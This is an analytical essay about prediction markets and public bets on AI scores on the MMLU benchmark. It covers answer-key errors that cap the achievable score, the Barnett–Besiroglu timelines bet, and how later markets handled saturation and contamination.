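The dispute over methods also came up in a much smaller Manifold market, *Did Google intentionally announce Gemini Ultra in a state barely outperforming GPT-4*, about whether Google had held back to avoid speeding up a race between AI companies. Its description includes a caveat that the benchmark comparison mixed "CoT@32 vs. CoT@8", but this is a misreading of Google's table, where CoT@8 is the set-up for Gemini Pro, not GPT-4. In a copy from April 2025, the market had ten traders and a price of 7%.

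Other traders bet on Chatbot Arena, a ranking that neither company controlled, in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and their votes determine the ratings. The user VictorsOtherVector created a market on whether Gemini Ultra would be rated above "an OpenAI's GPT-4 model" there before 1 May 2024. Accrue lists it with 48 traders and about Ṁ17,000 of bets, nearly three times the amount bet on hyperion's market. The wording avoids disputes about prompts or solved examples, but traders could still dispute which GPT-4 model counted, because the ranking listed several and "an" suggests that beating the weakest would be enough.

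### Two Metaculus questions

Metaculus had a question about the score itself, *What MMLU benchmark score will Google DeepMind's Gemini model have on release?* (2023). It opened on 27 October 2023, attracted nine forecasters and resolved on 6 December, the day of the announcement. No outsider could have tested Gemini Ultra by then, so the resolution had to rely on Google's own figures. Google published both 90.04% and 83.7% for Ultra that day, along with two scores for Pro, and the question's title doesn't specify which model or method should count.

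A much older Metaculus question, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), was still open two years later, so Google's announcement evidently didn't settle it. The question dates from the month in which Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU, and it can stay open until the end of 2040. Its title refers to "competency" rather than a score, so whether 90.04% should have been enough depends on how the detailed criteria define that word and which test methods they allow.

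The forecasts on the question are a poor guide to whether AI had met the standard. In November 2025 the median forecast was August 2025, which had already passed. The forecasters had probably stopped paying attention, although the median taken literally means they thought a model had probably qualified already and nobody had resolved the question. Metaculus had shown the same 86 forecasters and almost the same dates in July, when the median was 28 July 2025. Anyone still following the question should have moved their forecast later as the months passed without a resolution, or pressed for a decision.

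## Thresholds near the top of the test and the effect of saturation

Some of MMLU's official answers are wrong, so even a model that knew every right answer would probably score below 99%. Traders betting on the 86.4% threshold could ignore these errors, because a model can be marked wrong on those questions and still pass.

### How many questions are flawed

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions in each of the 57 subjects, or 5,700 in all. The experts first judged whether each question and its options were clear. They then checked whether exactly one option was right and whether the official key marked that option as correct, consulting the original source when they could find it.

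More than 9% of these questions had a flaw. The experts checked the same number of questions in every subject, so small subjects count as much as large ones in that figure. After adjusting for subject size, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of the whole test, or about 910 questions, is flawed.

Virology is the worst subject, with flaws in 57 of the 100 questions checked. The paper's chart shows 33 wrong answer keys, 14 unclear questions and 4 questions with more than one right answer, though its text gives 30 and 15 for the first two. Many of the wrong keys belong to easy questions, such as how to describe a pandemic, which suggests that the answers got scrambled between the textbook and the dataset. Logical fallacies had flaws in 26% of questions and college chemistry in more than 20%. The experts agreed perfectly on which formal logic questions were flawed but less well on virology,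 so another panel might get a different count for virology.

A wrong answer key does more damage than an unclear question, because a model then gets the point only by choosing the wrong answer. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include, but a model may still pick the intended option. Law questions often omit which country's law applies, but a model that assumes US law will usually match the key.

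### The highest score an accurate model can get

Suppose a share *w* of the questions have a wrong key. A model that always gives the right answer loses all of them, so it can score at most 1 − *w*. It may also lose points on questions with other flaws. If those are a share *u* of the test, and the model happens to match the key on a fraction *g* of them, its score is:

1 − *w* − *u*(1 − *g*)

In virology, *w* is about 0.33 and *u* about 0.24. A perfect virologist who always correctly guessed what the unclear questions meant would score 67%, and one who did so half the time would score 55%. The ten leading models in the paper's comparison scored between 55% and 60% on virology. They scored between 86% and 93% on the sound questions alone, so flaws in the test caused most of their apparent errors.

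Removing the flawed questions also changes the rankings, though the changes mean less than the paper implies. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first. But only 43 sound questions remained, and a single question separated first place from fifth.

The ceiling for the whole test depends on how many of the flawed questions have wrong keys. If all of them did, an accurate model could score at most 93.5%. If the proportion were the same as in virology, *w* would be about 3.8% and the ceiling 96.2%. Virology has unusually many wrong keys, so the true ceiling may be higher. Still, an accurate model can't score 100% if even one key is wrong, and it can't reach 99% once *w* exceeds 1%, which takes wrong keys in only about 15% of the flawed questions.

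A model can exceed this ceiling if it has learned the wrong answers, for instance through contamination. In professional law and formal logic, models did at least as well on flawed questions as on sound ones, and Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised some of the answers. That may be right for formal logic, but in law a model that assumes US law would match many of the keys without memorising them.

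### Scores since 2025

The highest MMLU score in OpenAI's published table, *simple-evals*, is 93.3%, for its reasoning model o3 at the "high" setting, which lets the model reason for longer. That is half a point above o3's score at the low setting, 92.8%. On GPQA, a harder test of graduate-level science, moving from the low to the high setting raised o3's score by nearly five points, from 78.6% to 83.4%. A smaller gain on MMLU is what one would expect if the test was saturated.

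o3's 93.3% is also very close to the 93.5% that a model would get by answering every sound question correctly and losing every flawed one. This may be a coincidence, because o3 probably matched the key on some flawed questions and missed some sound ones.

OpenAI stopped adding models to that table in July 2025, but its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published the next month for two models that anyone can download, still includes MMLU scores at three levels of reasoning. The larger model scored 85.9%, 88.0% and 90.0%. Its score at the lowest level would have missed a market threshold set at GPT-4's 86.4%. Its score at the highest level would have met a threshold of "at least 90%" but might not have met one of "more than 90%".

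Developers of small models still found the test useful in October 2026. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, compares small base models on MMLU and on MMLU-Redux, the set of questions that Gema and colleagues checked. With five examples in the prompt, the MMLU-Redux scores range from 44.4% to 78.5%, a range wide enough that errors in the answer key make little difference to the comparison.

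### Bets on 99% and 100%

The user Nadja_L created the Manifold market *Will a text model achieve 100% performance on the MMLU* after watching a video that predicted it. The market resolves YES if a technical document, a published article or the website Papers with Code lists a model at 100% by 28 June 2028. In a copy from April 2025 the price was 28%, which is very weak evidence because the market had only three traders and Ṁ40 of bets.

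An accurate model can't score 100% because some of the official answers are wrong, but the market could still resolve YES. The rules don't exclude contamination, so a researcher could train a model on the test and its official answers, including the wrong ones, and publish the result as a demonstration, much as Yang and colleagues did with their reworded questions. A developer might also round 99.6% up to 100%. A bet on YES therefore depends mainly on whether someone will publish such a result, and only slightly on how accurate models become.

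The same copy lists two markets from a series called "MMLU 99%", on whether the best average score would pass 99% by a given date. The price was 6% for the start of 2026 and 44% for the start of 2028. The 6% may have been higher than traders' own estimate, because anyone who thought the chance was zero could buy NO at about Ṁ0.94 but would have to tie up the mana for eight months to earn about 6%.

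The 44% probability is harder to justify. A NO share cost about Ṁ0.56 and would pay Ṁ1 in under three years, a return of nearly 80% for anyone confident that errors in the answer key would keep scores below 99%. Traders may have extended the trend in scores without considering where it had to stop, or too few of them may have looked at the market.

o3's 93.3% is 5.7 points below 99%, or about 800 questions. On that evidence the market for the start of 2026 should have resolved NO. The one for 2028 still has a year to run, and 44% looks far too high unless it counts contaminated models or a corrected version of the test.

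### More than 80% in every subject

In April 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered a bet with real money. They were responding to a post which gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, bet that no more than one of these seven things would happen by a deadline:

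- A model scores above 80% in every MMLU subject.
- A laboratory trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion to rent.
- A model scores above 90% on the MATH competition problems without a calculator.
- A model solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt.
- An AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
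- A robot reliably does the dishes with an ordinary dishwasher and puts them away, at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 with a deadline of 1 January 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 with a deadline of 1 January 2030. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose the longer bet, but it still made sense for him because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

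For MMLU, a public document had to show an average of "more than 80.0% on every task". The bet excluded results from cheating, which it defined as breaking the rules in the original paper or having some of the test in the training data. Taken literally, the rule on training data could exclude almost any large model, because the questions came from free websites.

An average lets a model make up for weak subjects with strong ones. If a model scores 96% in 56 subjects and 60% in the last, its average over subjects is above 95%, but it fails the bet's condition. GPT-4 had this problem. Mai and Liang measured its average at 82.4%, but the results from their testing program that Gema and colleagues use have it at 60% in virology, 55% in college chemistry and 73% in professional law. Other leading models of mid-2024 did little better in those subjects:

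| Subject | Best score, all questions | Best score, sound questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 60% | 93% |
| College chemistry | 65% | 76% |
| Professional law | 75% | 77% |
| Logical fallacies | 93% | 100% |
| Human sexuality | 94% | 98% |

In chemistry and law, the models fell short even on the error-free questions, so a better model could close the gap. In virology, they already did well enough on those questions, but wrong answer keys lowered their scores. An accurate model could score at most about 67% in virology. That estimate is based on 100 questions and has a standard error of about five points, so 80% is still well out of reach. The condition may therefore have been impossible to meet unless a model learned wrong answers.

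A model could also fail through bad luck in any of the 57 subjects. If every subject had 100 sound questions and a model had an 85% chance of getting each one right, it would miss the mark in any one subject about 11% of the time, and its chance of passing all 57 would be well under 1%. With a 90% chance on each question, it would pass them all about nine times in ten. Most real subjects have more than 100 questions, which reduces the role of luck.

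Barnett came to think the MMLU condition was too easy. In a retrospective, he explained that random guessing scores 25%, not 20% as he had believed, so 80% didn't show much competence. Another user replied that 80% was still hard, given that non-specialists score about 35%. Neither mentioned the errors in MMLU's answer key.

His confidence had dropped in mid-2022, when Google's Minerva scored over 50% on MATH. He then looked through the MATH problems, judged about 80% of them to be routine, and put his chance of winning at 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He later found weaknesses in most of the other conditions too. For example, incorrect programs could pass the tests in APPS. The dishwashing robot was the only condition he still thought they had got right.

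Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. He didn't believe he had lost yet, and he doubted GPT-4 had passed 80% in every subject. But he thought he would very probably lose, had little interest in winning on a technicality, and preferred to settle immediately. He had also said he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023, and the note announcing it gives no reason. One of the winners confirmed that both had paid.

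They would probably have lost anyway. *simple-evals* lists a MATH score of 98.1% for o3 at the high setting, and the University of Manchester (2026) dates AI's first gold-medal performance on Mathematical Olympiad questions to 2025. If both results met the bet's detailed rules, they were the two events needed, and the outcome did not depend on the MMLU condition.

Austin's market on the bet, Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, was to resolve YES if no more than one of the seven events happened by the end of 2025. In February 2025 it had 17 traders and a price of 8%, even though both men had conceded more than a year before. Someone who took "win their bet" literally would have expected a NO in December 2023, but Austin left the market open, apparently to wait for the events themselves. The price had been 9% in September 2024, when Manifold's version for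 2030 was at 1.9%. The market should have resolved NO on either reading.

### How later markets were worded

From 2025, some market creators tried to plan for saturation. Manifold's *Will the highest-scoring LLM on Dec 31, 2026 show <10% improvement* compares the best models of 2025 and 2026 by their average score on five tests, including MMLU. If scores on a test exceed 98%, the most widely used replacement takes its place. This rule works for tests on which models can score above 98%, but MMLU may never be replaced, because errors in its answer key could keep even an accurate model below that threshold.

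The 10% target has a similar problem. The market's description gives about 90.2% as the leading MMLU score in August 2025, but o3 had already scored 93.3%. A 10% improvement on that would be 102.6%. The other four tests may have more room for improvement, but the higher the 2025 average, the closer the market comes to an automatic YES. One trader bought YES with the comment that the tests were "saturated or close enough".

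Others spelled out how a model may take the test. Manifold's *Size of smallest open-source LLM marching GPT 3.5's performance in 2025?* accepts a score of 70% on MMLU with at most five examples. It allows chain of thought, excludes models trained directly on the task, and defines open-source as having weights that people can download and run. These rules would have prevented most of the arguments over the earlier markets. Errors in the answer key also hardly matter at a threshold of 70%.

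The rules are looser about evidence, and the creator was willing to accept a Reddit post. The rules also allow Global-MMLU, a related test, as a substitute, although scores on related tests can differ considerably. In OpenAI's model card, for example, the larger gpt-oss model scores 90.0% on MMLU but 81.3% on MMMLU, a multilingual version.

Many traders moved on to harder tests. According to Hendrycks, MMLU's first author, Elon Musk said of MMLU, "These are undergrad level" (Fortune, 2025). Hendrycks led the creation of Humanity's Last Exam, for which professors and other experts submitted questions.

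Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* had 77 traders and Ṁ76,000 of bets by August 2025. The market is resolved using a leaderboard run by Scale AI, which helped create the exam, and a score exactly on the boundary between two answers counts towards the higher one. If an MMLU market had named a leaderboard in this way, nobody could have argued over whether to use a developer's figure or an independent one. If Scale stops updating the leaderboard, as OpenAI did with its table, the result will come from a consensus of reliable sources or moderators. The creator originally kept the right to decide which models counted, but gave it up after noticing they were building a large position.

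Traders still found gaps. One asked whether models could search the web, and another pointed out that the exam's questions were public, so developers could train on them. Scale and its partner kept some questions private to detect this, but traders couldn't tell whether Scale would remove a suspicious score or just add a footnote.

Under the rules of Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, the creator can adjust or disqualify a result if contamination has substantially raised a model's score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. That requires evidence that contamination raised the score, which Meta couldn't produce for its own model on MMLU. The rules also limit the cost of computing to what a human would earn for the same work, and they forbid generating many answers and letting a grader pick the best. A majority vote among a model's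 own answers would still be allowed, since it doesn't use the answer key.

A Manifold market on when AI will reach 95% on Humanity's Last Exam is more permissive. Its rules allow unlimited computing and accept papers, preprints or independent evaluations. If no model reaches 95% by 2040, the market resolves N/A, so traders can't profit by betting that it will never happen. This would be a particular drawback if the exam's answer key had enough errors to put 95% out of reach.

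Creators also disagree about whose scores to trust. Manifold's *Will any frontier model score LOWER than its predecessor*, which runs to the end of 2026 and covers MMLU among other tests, counts only scores published by the laboratory itself. This rule avoids conflicts between evaluators, but as one trader betting on NO pointed out, a laboratory can prevent a YES by withholding a bad result. In November 2025 the creator of another Manifold market couldn't decide between an independent evaluation by Epoch AI, which gave models weaker supporting software, and the highest score anyone had reported, so the creator asked someone uninvolved to guess which model was best.
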